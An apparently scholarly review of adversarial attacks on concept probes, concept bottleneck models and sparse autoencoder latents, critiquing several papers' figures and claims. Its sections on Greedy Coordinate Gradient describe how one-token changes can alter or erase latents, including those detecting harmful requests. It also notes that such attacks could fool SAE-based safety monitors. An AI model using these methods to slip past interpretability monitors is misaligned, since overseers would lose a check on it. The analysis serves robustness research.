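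Sinha and colleagues also ran the attack without its concept term, which they call a standard adversarial attack. It erased only 4% of concepts on digits, 1% on birds and none on knees. If the attack changed the labels, that would be an important result, because nearly every targeted concept stayed on the same side of its threshold. But it is unclear whether it did, because in the printed formulas the objective lowers the score of the original label, whereas the algorithm raises it.

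Other details make the attacks hard to reproduce:

- **Scale.** The budgets are 0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for knees, which can't all be on the same scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.2 is 51 brightness steps, over six times the common 8/255, and probably visible.
- **Reach.** The erasure attack takes at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it can't move any pixel value by more than 0.1. Yet raising the bird budget from 0.2 to 0.4 increased its success from 65% to 99%. The experiment must have used other settings.
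- **Stopping.** The introduction and confounding algorithms return the last image of the run. If a label change ended the run, that image breaks the constraint, and the tables don't separate such cases.

None of this makes the main finding unlikely, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### What the defence costs

The defence is a form of adversarial training. At each training step, an inner loop perturbs the images to make the concept outputs as wrong as possible, and the network then learns to predict the original concepts from the perturbed images too. As the table shows, this cut erasure by more than half on every dataset, and almost to zero on the knee dataset.

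The figures for birds don't support the appendix's claim that the standard and defended models have similar errors. The defence raised the joint model's label error from 19% to 27% and its concept error from 13% to 19%. On clean photographs, the defended hybrid model got 18% of concepts wrong, or about 20 of the 112 for each bird, while the undefended sequential model got 7% wrong, or about eight. A user who expects few attacks would be better off with the sequential model.

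The loss in accuracy was smaller on the knee task. The joint model's label error rose from 0.38 to 0.44 on the grading scale, while its concept error fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55.

### The smallest concept change that alters the label

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, turned the problem around and asked how far the concept outputs have to move before the label changes. The study used 15 bird species, 312 attributes and a linear label part, so the score of label $k$ is $w_k \cdot c + b_k$. For current label $y$ and target $t$, the smallest change that lets $t$ overtake $y$ is

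$$\delta_c = \frac{m + e}{\|w_t - w_y\|_2^2}\,(w_t - w_y), \qquad m = (w_y - w_t) \cdot c + b_y - b_t$$

where $m$ is the lead of $y$ over $t$ and $e$ is a tiny constant that pushes the result past the boundary.

This is the DeepFool step. The gradient of $m$ with respect to the concepts is $w_y - w_t$, so DeepFool would move by $-m(w_y - w_t)/\|w_y - w_t\|_2^2$, which is the same vector because the minus sign turns $w_y - w_t$ into $w_t - w_y$. Like DeepFool, Sridhar's measure takes the shortest result over all targets. A single step is exact because the label part is linear.

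Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a longer $\delta_c$, with weight $\lambda_s$. The abstract reports that it raised the smallest successful perturbation from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. The paper's own table pairs the numbers differently:

| Weight $\lambda_s$ | Perturbation norm | Accuracy | Attackability |
|---|---|---|---|
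| 0 | 0.46 | 72.2% | 2.196 |
| 0.004 | 0.58 | 77.3% | 1.736 |
| 0.083 | 14.30 | 70.2% | 0.070 |
| 0.100 | 4,249.58 | 61.6% | 0.000 |
| 0.300 | 49,129,937 | 54.9% | 0.000 |

The model with a norm above 4,200 lost 10.6 percentage points, while the one with a norm of 14.30 lost only two. Attackability is the average of 1/distance, and the norm is almost exactly 1/attackability, so the attackability and norm columns are not independent evidence.

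### A distance larger than the space

A norm of 4,200 can't be the smallest perturbation. Each of the 312 concept outputs lies between 0 and 1, so two concept vectors can be at most $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest point with another label were 4,200 away, every concept vector the network can produce would get the same label. With 15 species, such a network would be right about 7% of the time, not 61.6%.

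Even an average distance of 14.30 to the boundary is impossible for a network that gives many different labels. The concept vectors of two photographs with different labels are at most 17.7 apart, and the straight line between them has to leave the first label's region before it enters the second's. The two photographs' distances to the boundary therefore can't add up to more than 17.7.

The figures may come from a second formula in the paper, whose result the published algorithm returns by default. The formula makes the target lead each of the other 14 labels by the same tiny amount, which forces those 14 to tie. The result solves the equations but is usually much longer than necessary. It can also lie far outside the range from 0 to 1, where no image could produce it.

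SPECTRA's training term could inflate the distances too. In the first formula, the distance is the lead $m$ divided by the length of $w_t - w_y$. If the lead is 1 and the length is 0.5, the distance is 2. If training shrinks the length to 0.0002 while the constants $b_y$ and $b_t$ keep the lead at 1, the distance becomes 5,000. But the concepts then have almost no influence on the choice between the two labels, which defeats the purpose of a bottleneck.

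### From concepts back to pixels

An attacker can usually change only the image. Although Sridhar's abstract describes perturbations of input pixels, the paper measures distances only in concept space. Pixel perturbations appear only in two illustrations, a PGD attack on one albatross and a noise attack on another. In both, the undefended model's label changed and the defended model's did not, but two examples are too few to establish a success rate.

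The paper connects the two spaces with a theorem, which assumes that the concept part's output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the pixels. This correctly implies that a concept change of length $\|\delta_c\|$ needs a pixel change of at least $\|\delta_c\|/L$. The theorem goes further and states that the larger of two concept changes always needs a larger pixel change, by at least the difference in their lengths divided by $L$.

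That doesn't follow. A counterexample is a model with two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, and concept outputs $a$ and $0.1b$, so that $L = 1$. Raising the first output by 0.5 takes a pixel change of 0.5, while raising the second by 0.1 takes a pixel change of 1. The larger concept change therefore needs the smaller pixel change, even though the model meets every condition of the theorem.

A larger distance in concept space may still make pixel attacks harder in practice. An ordinary PGD attack on both models, with the same budget and a few hundred photographs, would test this.

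### Attacking through an image generator

In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard classifier with a post-hoc bottleneck model that uses the same underlying network. The post-hoc model reads concepts from a frozen network along directions like CAVs, so it is closer to the probes in earlier sections than the models of Koh and colleagues are.

An image generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture of a bird, and an added layer inside the generator represents 15 concepts. Instead of perturbing pixels directly, an attacker can change the latent code, which alters the picture in many ways at once, or the concepts in the added layer. Both classifiers then label the resulting picture. The test used only generated pictures on which the classifiers agreed before the attack.

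The strongest test was Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, run through the whole pipeline. The table gives the percentage of pictures that kept their label.

| What the attack changes | Budget | Standard classifier | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

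The bottleneck model resisted latent attacks better but concept attacks worse. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 200 pictures, the size the paper uses in other tests. If the sample was that size, the three-point gap in the last row amounts to only six pictures and could easily be chance, while the gaps of 11.5 and 15.5 points are more convincing.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models are vulnerable to concept attacks because the bottleneck is a new attack interface. But the attack changes the generator's concepts, not the classifier's concept layer, so it also works on a classifier without one. It is equally possible that the bottleneck model is responding correctly. If the generator redraws a bird with a different wing colour, the picture may now show another species, and a model that relies on wing colour should change its label.

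Their certified results point the other way for latent changes. They used randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and the most common label wins. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top label wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, then no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

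can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is about 0.13. For birds at that noise level, the average guaranteed distance was 0.103 for the standard classifier and 0.092 for the bottleneck model.

The two results are compatible, because smoothing depends on how a classifier handles random noise, while Auto-PGD searches for the worst case. With a 10% chance of flipping each concept, the guarantees for the bird pictures covered an average of 0.002 flips for the standard classifier and 0.001 for the bottleneck model, so almost no picture had a guarantee against even one flipped concept.

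The underlying network also matters. On a set of everyday objects and animals with ten extra, similar labels, random latent noise changed the bottleneck model's label less often than the standard classifier's when both used a ResNet-50. With a DenseNet-161, the bottleneck model's label changed more often, and at a noise budget of 0.3 the rates were 10.0% for the bottleneck model and 6.7% for the standard classifier. It would be premature to claim that bottlenecks generally help or hurt robustness.

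### What ordinary image damage does

Concept outputs also change a great deal without an attack. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) damaged photographs in ten ways, including noise, blur, fog and dead pixels, and fed them to three bottleneck models built on the same frozen CLIP encoder. At the highest severity, the strongest concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the model, and few of the original top five concepts stayed in the top five.

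CLIP's representation of the whole image seemed to change much less, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between clean and damaged versions. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues conclude that the damage appears mainly in the concept outputs. But 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing the average similarity between unrelated photographs, and small shifts in the scores of thousands of concepts can completely change their ranking.

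One model, DCBM, takes its concepts from clusters of image fragments and amplifies those shifts when it scales the scores. In a photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the strongest concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The model divides each score by its usual spread, here 0.00003, so the scaled score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the label changed to "American egret".

The other two bottleneck models, LF-CBM and PCBM, derive their concepts from names. The paper also includes a control, a linear classifier that takes CLIP's representation as input and uses no concepts. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under damage of medium severity.

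| Model | Loss on ImageNet | Loss on birds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no concepts | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| DCBM | 24.7 | 40.7 |
| LF-CBM | 22.3 | 35.4 |
| PCBM | 22.3 | 26.9 |

On ImageNet, the bottleneck models lost about as much as the classifier without concepts, so most of the damage had probably already happened in CLIP. On birds, all three bottleneck models lost more than that classifier, which suggests that their concept layers added to the damage.

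The corruption results set a demanding baseline for studies of attacks. If heavy noise or missing pixels usually change the top concept too, such a change is weak evidence of an adversary. The comparison isn't exact, because severe corruption can hide a concept that an adversarial perturbation would leave visible, and a lower score for that concept may then be correct.

Some concepts were much more stable than others. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues measured how far each one moved under damage, removed the least stable and retrained the label part on clean images. Keeping a quarter of DCBM's 1,024 bird concepts raised its accuracy by 9.5 points on damaged photographs and lowered it by 0.5 points on clean ones. Random subsets of the same size never beat the full model on damaged photographs. The gains were smaller elsewhere, at 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet. The measurement would be easy to repeat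 with adversarial perturbations instead of noise, and would show whether the concepts that are stable under this damage are also stable under attack.

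## Sparse autoencoder features and linear probes under a one-word change

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns units, called latents, from a network's activations, without the list of concepts that a concept bottleneck model needs before training. People then name each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it. Researchers mostly use SAEs on language models, so an attack on the latents has to change words instead of pixels.

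### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE encodes the activations by computing a score for every latent and setting most of the scores to zero. It then decodes, using the remaining latents to reconstruct the original activations:

$$s = \text{keep}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d s + b_d$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations, $s$ the list of latents and $\hat{z}$ the reconstruction. Training makes $\|z - \hat{z}\|_2^2$ small while limiting how many latents are active. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest scores for each input. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold and keeps every score above it.

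A latent's score has the same formula as a linear probe's. But a "striped" probe is trained on labelled pictures, whereas an SAE is trained without labels, so a latent's name may be wrong. A latent also becomes zero when its score falls even slightly below the cutoff.

Some latents stop activating during training and then have little chance to learn. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a way to revive these "dead" latents by training them on the part of the activations that the other latents fail to reconstruct. Dead latents matter for attacks because no input can activate them.

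### Searching for one token

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a text can't contain slightly more of a word. Gradients still help, because a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. If $e$ is the current token's embedding and $e'$ a possible replacement's, the loss $L$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla_e L \cdot (e' - e)$$

The estimate is rough because replacing a token is one large jump, like the single step of the fast gradient sign method.

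Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore used the gradient only to choose candidates. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search that other researchers had devised to make language models produce harmful outputs. Each round works as follows:

- Rank the possible replacement tokens by their estimated effect and take the best 300.
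- Draw 100 or 200 of them at random, and run each altered text through the model and the SAE.
- Keep the best altered text if it beats the current one.

The search ran for 10 or 30 rounds, depending on the goal. The longest version tested up to 6,000 altered texts for one position. The search may still have missed the most damaging token, so its success rates are lower bounds on how vulnerable the latents are.

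The attack could either replace one token or add one at the end. For a text of $n$ tokens, Li and colleagues ran $n + 1$ separate attacks and averaged the results. An attacker who could choose the best position would do better than this average.

### Models, texts and goals

Li and colleagues attacked JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B, and a TopK SAE on Llama3-8B. The SAEs had about 16,000 to 131,000 latents. For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, they chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts, such as a business headline and a sports headline. They added a short prompt about its topic after each text, and read the latents at the end of that prompt.

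The goal of an untargeted attack was to make the latents differ from those of the original text, while the goal of a targeted attack was to make them resemble those of the other text in the pair. Either goal could apply to the whole set of strongest latents or to a single latent.

For the whole set, the measure is concept overlap. If $I_k(s)$ is the set of the $k$ strongest latents, the overlap between two texts is

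$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(s) \cap I_k(s')|}{k}$$

Suppose the five strongest latents for a sentence stand for "violin", "repair", "wood", "music" and "question", and after an attack the five strongest stand for "violin", "question", "engine", "metal" and "price". Two of the original five remain, so the overlap is 40%. In this example $k$ is 5. In the experiments, $k$ was the number of latents active for the other text in the pair.

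An attack on a single latent has a natural criterion for success, which an attack on overlap lacks. The latent works as a yes-or-no classifier with a decision boundary at its cutoff, so switching it on or off corresponds to misclassification in an attack on an image.

### What one token changed

The main results use layer 30 of Gemma2-9B, an SAE with 131,000 latents, and harmful instructions as the original texts. Untargeted attacks reduced the overlap with the original to roughly 20% to 30%. Li and colleagues treated two texts as unrelated if their overlap was below 30%, so by this measure, changing one token made a text about as different from its original as an unrelated text would be. Targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text.

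Attacks on single latents succeeded for over 60% of the chosen latents, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch a latent off. However, untargeted attempts to switch on the least active latents consistently failed. Li and colleagues think that most of these latents were dead. But they may just be the furthest from their cutoffs, so that one token would rarely be enough to switch on even a working latent. Searching a large collection of texts for any that activate these latents would help distinguish the two explanations.

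In the published examples where the attack switched latents off, latents that ranked between 3rd and 16th fell to between 1,247th and 53,728th. The search runs all its rounds and keeps lowering a latent's rank after the latent is off, so, as with images, the final rank overstates how far the attack had to lower it.

Li and colleagues also used another language model to generate 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original was only 66% to 73%, depending on the SAE. For the main SAE it was 68.7%, so a harmless synonym lowered the overlap about two-fifths as much as the attack did.

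The synonyms' average success rate at changing single latents was 0.0% for every SAE, so even the most disruptive of the 50 synonyms must nearly always have failed. Ordinary rewording seems to replace many of the weaker latents while leaving the strongest ones active.

### Did the model change too?

The SAE's only input is the model's activations, so its latents can't change unless the activations do. Either the activations changed a lot, or a small change in them had a large effect on the latents.

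To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's activations for each dataset. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then applied the probes to 600 attacked texts each and measured how much more often they missed their concept:

| Probe's concept | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | +2.3 points | +0.8 | 0.0 |
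| Business news | +1.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive film review | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Art or humanities | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

They concluded that their attacks "do not substantially alter the base model's internal representations", so the problem lay in the SAE. As a further check, they asked the models to summarise the attacked texts, and the inserted tokens rarely appeared in the summaries. In the first version of the paper, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they had written that the attacks barely affected the models' outputs. In the later version, they write that the attacks barely affected the models' activations, which requires different evidence.

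The table shows that the probes could still detect the broad topic, but this is weak evidence that the rest of the representation was unchanged. A business headline with one odd word is still about business, while a latent may represent something as narrow as falling sales. If the attack replaces "sales", that latent should switch off, but the "business" probe should still detect the topic.

The attack also did not target the probes, which might have failed more often if it had. The table counts only yes-or-no errors, so if an attack lowers a probe's score from 6 to 1, the probe still detects its concept and the miss rate stays the same. Reporting the average change in score would reveal such a drop. Comparing how far the activations moved under the attack with how far they moved under synonym swaps would test the claim about the model more directly.

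Li and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt that the model was stable. Untargeted attacks worked better in deeper layers, which they attribute to the fact that small changes to the input can cause disproportionate changes in the model's activations. Attacks made for one model also affected the latents of others, though less strongly. Separately trained SAEs are unlikely to share accidental flaws, so this transfer suggests that the new token changed something the models themselves represent.

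### When a changed latent is correct

A small adversarial change to an image usually leaves it looking the same, but replacing a single token can change what a text means. Li and colleagues assume that the number of edits roughly measures the change in meaning, but adding "not" is a single edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Many of the published replacements are unrelated words, pieces of program code or fragments of other languages, and some take the place of the word that carried most of the meaning. If the replacement is a piece of code, an SAE that activates a "program code" latent is representing the text correctly. This is more likely to matter because the text ends with a prompt, so the latents are read just before the model names the topic.

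Li and colleagues ran a small test that mostly avoids this problem. They took latents with clear meanings from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, and attacked sentences that strongly activated them. They measured each latent's activation at one word and changed a different word. In one case, the attack switched off a latent that responds to verbs such as "fled" and "fell" while leaving the sentence's verb in place. This is better evidence of fragility than the overlap results, but they show only two latents. Repeating the test on several hundred latents, with people judging whether the concept was still present, would give a much clearer answer.

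### Small changes that reorder the latents

Concept overlap can also exaggerate a change. In the following example, $k$ is 4 and no score changes by more than 0.1:

| Latent | Score before | Score after | In the top four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 4.90 | Before and after |
| B | 3.10 | 3.00 | Before and after |
| C | 2.05 | 1.95 | Before only |
| D | 2.00 | 1.90 | Before only |
| E | 1.95 | 2.05 | After only |
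| F | 1.90 | 2.00 | After only |

The overlap is 50%, although the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores is above 0.999. The two strongest latents keep their positions, much as the strongest latents remained after the synonym substitutions.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that this kind of reordering is common in TopK SAEs. They paraphrased texts and checked which latents stayed active. In one layer of GPT-2, 94.1% of the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Keeping more latents made the problem worse for rare latents, which activate on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. On average, 65% of these stayed active after a paraphrase when the SAE kept 32 latents, but only 50% did when it kept 128.

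Li and colleagues' overlap measure ranks latents, so it can magnify small changes even in JumpReLU SAEs, which don't rank them. Latents can also cross their own thresholds. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to nouns. This should preserve the noun's meaning, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, but typically 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun switched off. In their main example, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had scores close to zero and few had strongly negative scores, so most had faded.

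These studies make the low overlap less surprising, but they don't explain the attacks on single latents. Small changes in rank rarely switch off one of the strongest latents, but the attack did so about 90% of the time, so it must have changed those latents' scores substantially, either because the text's meaning had changed or because the latents were fragile.

### Reading a broad concept from the latents

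Li and colleagues compared a few broad probes with many narrow latents, so their test doesn't separate the effect of a concept's breadth from the effect of reading it from latents instead of activations. A fairer comparison would read the same broad concept from both. Mei and Ma (2026) provide half of this comparison in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, using harmless changes such as irrelevant context, new formatting and altered punctuation.

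Linear probes were trained to detect harmful requests from the latents of sparse autoencoders on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probes' AUROC (the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one) stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, and between 4.2% and 9.5% of their decisions changed. Probes can therefore still detect a broad concept from latents even when many of those latents shift.

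Changes in individual latents can also cancel out in the probe's score. If two latents each have a weight of 0.5, and one falls by 2 while the other rises by 2, the score stays the same. A person reading the latents one by one would report that one concept had replaced another.

The decisions that did change often depended on a few latents. Mei and Ma picked out about 20 that responded strongly and consistently to each kind of change. Restoring these to their original values inside the probe reversed about 72% of its errors. This doesn't show that the latents affect the language model's behaviour, because the restoration changed only the probe's calculation.

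Nobody seems to have run token attacks on matched probes for activations and latents, which is the remaining half of the comparison. If both probes were equally stable, the results of Li and colleagues would mainly reflect the difference between broad and narrow concepts. If the probe on the latents failed much more often, the SAE would be the more likely cause.

### More stable autoencoders

No direct replication of Li and colleagues' attacks appears to exist either, but other researchers have measured how reliably latents activate without an attack. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent. Most latents activated reliably on the new texts, but 82 of the 1,347 that were easy to interpret activated on half or fewer of theirs. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed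 to activate their latents as indistinguishable from the real examples, so bad test texts explain few of the failures. The result may overstate how reliable SAE latents are, because the study's filters removed about four-fifths of the latents sampled.

Tian and colleagues also found that latents were less reliable on average in wider SAEs. In the synonym results, overlap was likewise slightly lower in the wider SAE for each Gemma model. But when Huang and colleagues varied width and the number of active latents separately, width alone made little difference.

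They then tried to fix the problem during training by adding a penalty when a latent that was active on the original text doesn't, on a paraphrase, score clearly above the latents just below the cutoff. On GPT-2, this raised the survival rate of rare latents from 46.7% to 55.5% on new texts, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The rate rose from 92.9% to 94.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell from 64.7% to 63.9% on Gemma-2-9B. The fix therefore doesn't generalize well across models, and its effect on deliberate attacks is unknown.

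*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a more mathematical approach. Its design penalises the squared size of the latents with weight $\lambda$, which gives a proved bound on the ideal latents that the encoder learns to approximate:

$$\|s_1 - s_2\|_2 \le \frac{\|z_1 - z_2\|_2}{2\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, these latents can move at most half as far as the activations. This would limit how much an SAE can magnify a small change, but the ranking could still change. In the table of six latents above, the scores move by only 0.24 in L2 norm, and half of the top four still change. The bound also allows the latents to move far if the new token moves the activations a long way.

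Another option is to train some of the units on named concepts. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this for image networks in *Concept-SAE*, which makes those units much like concept probes. They attacked photographs of faces with the fast gradient sign method and measured how far the concept scores shifted at each layer, on a scale where 0 means no change. In a ResNet-18, the shift grew with depth from 0.066 to 0.109. In a vision transformer, it was largest at layer 4, at 0.225, and fell to 0.119 by the last layer. These results count against the suggestion from the fruit experiment that attacks change concept readings only in later layers, although a comparison with random noise is needed to show how much of the early shift is specific to attacks.

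*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) instead examines whether inserting an SAE into a running language model makes the model itself harder to attack, and finds that it often does.

Averaging over many texts may be the simplest way to get a steadier reading. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), for example, selects latents for personality traits by comparing how often they activate across 500 pairs of texts. It reports that the chosen latents still met its selection thresholds after a language model had paraphrased every text. That is reassuring for someone studying what a latent generally represents, but a safety monitor has to judge each prompt separately, so averaging can't protect it from an attack on a single prompt.

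## Whether the probe knows its concept and whether the attack tests it

A concept probe, like a sparse autoencoder latent, can have the wrong name, because it may learn to detect something else that its training pictures share. The attack can also fail to test the probe, because a perturbation designed to change the label may barely affect the probe. Either problem can make a probe look more robust or more fragile than it is.

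### Probes that never saw their concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes without any images of the target concept, using 50 of other probes' mistakes as each probe's positive examples. For "car", these included pictures of roads and buildings. The probes still detected their target concepts with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Their advantage over guessing was therefore about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage. All the probes read a late layer of ResNet50. The 148 concepts were kinds of object, such as cars and buildings, from a photo collection that includes an outline of each object.

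This shows that high accuracy doesn't prove a probe has learned its concept. It is weaker evidence that ordinary probes rely on context, because the experiment uses pictures that a probe got wrong. Suppose a "horse" probe responded only to horses, apart from random noise in the activations. Its mistakes would be pictures whose noise happened to point in the "horse" direction. A new probe trained on those pictures would find the same direction and recognise real horses, even though context had played no part.

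A test with new backgrounds gives better evidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test picture with a random picture that lacked the concept, and the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Some of the fall may come from the unnatural composites, which could also make ResNet50 itself less accurate. But probes trained on the objects' outlines lost only four percentage points, so the composites can't have hidden the objects completely.

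The probes learned something relevant. Moving the activations along the "dog" direction raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other labels.

### Measuring concept alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use the term "concept alignment" for how well a probe captures its intended concept, and propose three kinds of measure for it. One is hard accuracy, the probe's accuracy on pictures with new backgrounds.

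The segmentation score measures where in the picture the probe's evidence comes from. Each activation in a convolutional layer belongs to a grid position, so the probe's total splits into one contribution per position. The score is the share of the positive contributions inside the object's outline. If four positions contribute 3, 1, 4 and −2, and the object covers the first two, the score is 4/8, or 0.5. If a probe's evidence were spread evenly, its score would equal the fraction of the picture that the object fills, so a low score may only mean that the object is small.

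Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe responds to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If the probe's vector $v$ has length 1 and a change moves the activations of picture $i$ by $\Delta z_i$, the score over $N$ pictures is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\|\Delta z_i\|}$$

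A score of 1 means that the activations always moved at right angles to the probe's direction. But a random direction in a layer with 100,000 activations would score above 0.99 on average, higher than the ordinary probes, which scored between 0.938 and 0.989 on the four changes. A vector that detects nothing would then be rated more robust than a working probe. Adversarial tests have the same problem, because a steady reading is little evidence of robustness unless the probe also responds when its concept really changes.

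The table compares the main probe types. An outline-trained probe learns to predict which grid positions contain the object. A pooled probe gives each filter the same weight at every position, so it has far fewer weights to learn.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
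| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Outline-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Logistic and outline-trained, averaged | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Outline-trained, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Averaged, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

Outline-trained probes did best on the alignment measures, but training them requires outlines, and they often learned textures, such as shiny metal for "car". The pooled average looks like the best compromise. Still, no probe type correctly classified more than 61% of the pictures with new backgrounds, so choosing a better one solves only a small part of the problem.

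The difference of means, a popular remedy for unstable CAVs, had the lowest hard accuracy, and more training pictures didn't help. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, the one without grass barely changes the average, whereas a trained classifier can adjust to it.

### How context misleads an adversarial test

Suppose a layer contains a horse signal $h$ and a grass signal $g$, and the network's margin for "horse" is $h + g - 1.2$. A faithful probe has the score $2h - 1$. A context probe, which relies mostly on grass, has the score $0.5h + 2g - 1$. The table shows two attacks that change the label.

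| Image | $h$ | $g$ | Label margin | Faithful probe | Context probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Attack removes the horse signal | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −1 | 1 |
| Attack removes the grass signal | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The context probe still detects a horse after one attack removes the horse signal, but stops detecting the horse after a second attack that leaves the signal intact. A researcher might call the probe robust to the first attack and fragile to the second, although both results depend mainly on grass.

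Attacking pictures that show the object against a new background would help test whether the attack affects detection of the concept itself, as long as the probe classifies those pictures correctly before the attack. If a "horse" probe detects a horse in a kitchen, it isn't relying on grass in that picture.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suggest correcting the probe by subtracting the part of its direction shared with the probe trained on mistakes. For "car", this made roads and plants less prominent in images generated to activate the probe. But if selecting the mistakes also selects for some of the real concept, as in the noise example, the subtraction would remove that too.

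### Attacking the rule that links concepts to a label

An ordinary attack does not control its effect on the probes, but the rule-breaking attack that Dankworth and colleagues proposed in a 2025 position paper includes the probes' outputs in its goal. The attack tries to break a "concept-based property", which is their term for a rule with concepts on one side and labels on the other. For example, to break the rule "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", the attack must produce an input that the probes identify as red and octagonal but the model does not label a stop sign.

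The network and the probes give confidences between 0 and 1, so the rule needs a graded truth value. In the product version, "and" means multiplying and "not" means subtracting from 1. If the confidences for "red", "octagonal" and "stop sign" are $r$, $o$ and $s$, then

$$\text{violation} = r \cdot o \cdot (1 - s)$$

and the truth value of the rule is 1 minus the violation. Two other versions use the smallest of the three terms, or add the terms, subtract 2 and replace a negative result with zero (the Łukasiewicz version).

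| Image | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Violation, product | Violation, minimum | Violation, Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.036 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ordinary attack | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Joint attack | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.648 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both attacks remove the label. The ordinary attack also removes "octagonal", so the outputs remain consistent with the rule. The joint attack keeps both concepts, so the outputs contradict the rule.

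For the rule "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign", lowering "octagonal" from 0.8 to 0.1 while "stop sign" stays at 0.95 raises the violation from 0.19 to 0.855.

Any gradient attack can try to increase the violation, but its behavior depends on the logic used to compute it. With the product version, the violation of the stop-sign rule is at first 16 times more sensitive to the "stop sign" confidence than to "octagonal". The early steps therefore resemble an ordinary attack and may lower "octagonal" too. With the Łukasiewicz version, the original image's total is −0.25, which is clipped to zero. Small changes to the image leave the violation at zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attack can't start.

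A successful joint attack doesn't show which part of the system is at fault. If the "octagonal" probe mostly detects the pole and sky around road signs, the attack can keep the probe's reading high even after the network no longer represents the octagon. If the probe mostly detects stop signs, the attack will probably fail, and the network will seem to follow the rule.

### Why a smaller target is not a faster search

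The paper proves that an ordinary untargeted attack also accepts every label output that breaks the rule "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". The proof is simple, because breaking the rule requires the labels "red", "octagonal" and "not a stop sign", while the untargeted attack requires only "not a stop sign".

By the paper's definitions, the two sets of label outputs are identical. A label output counts if some combination of concept outputs would complete the violation, and the definition allows every combination. The joint attack has a smaller target only if we count labels and concepts together. Three yes-or-no outputs have eight combinations, and four of them count as success for an ordinary attack but only one does for the joint attack.

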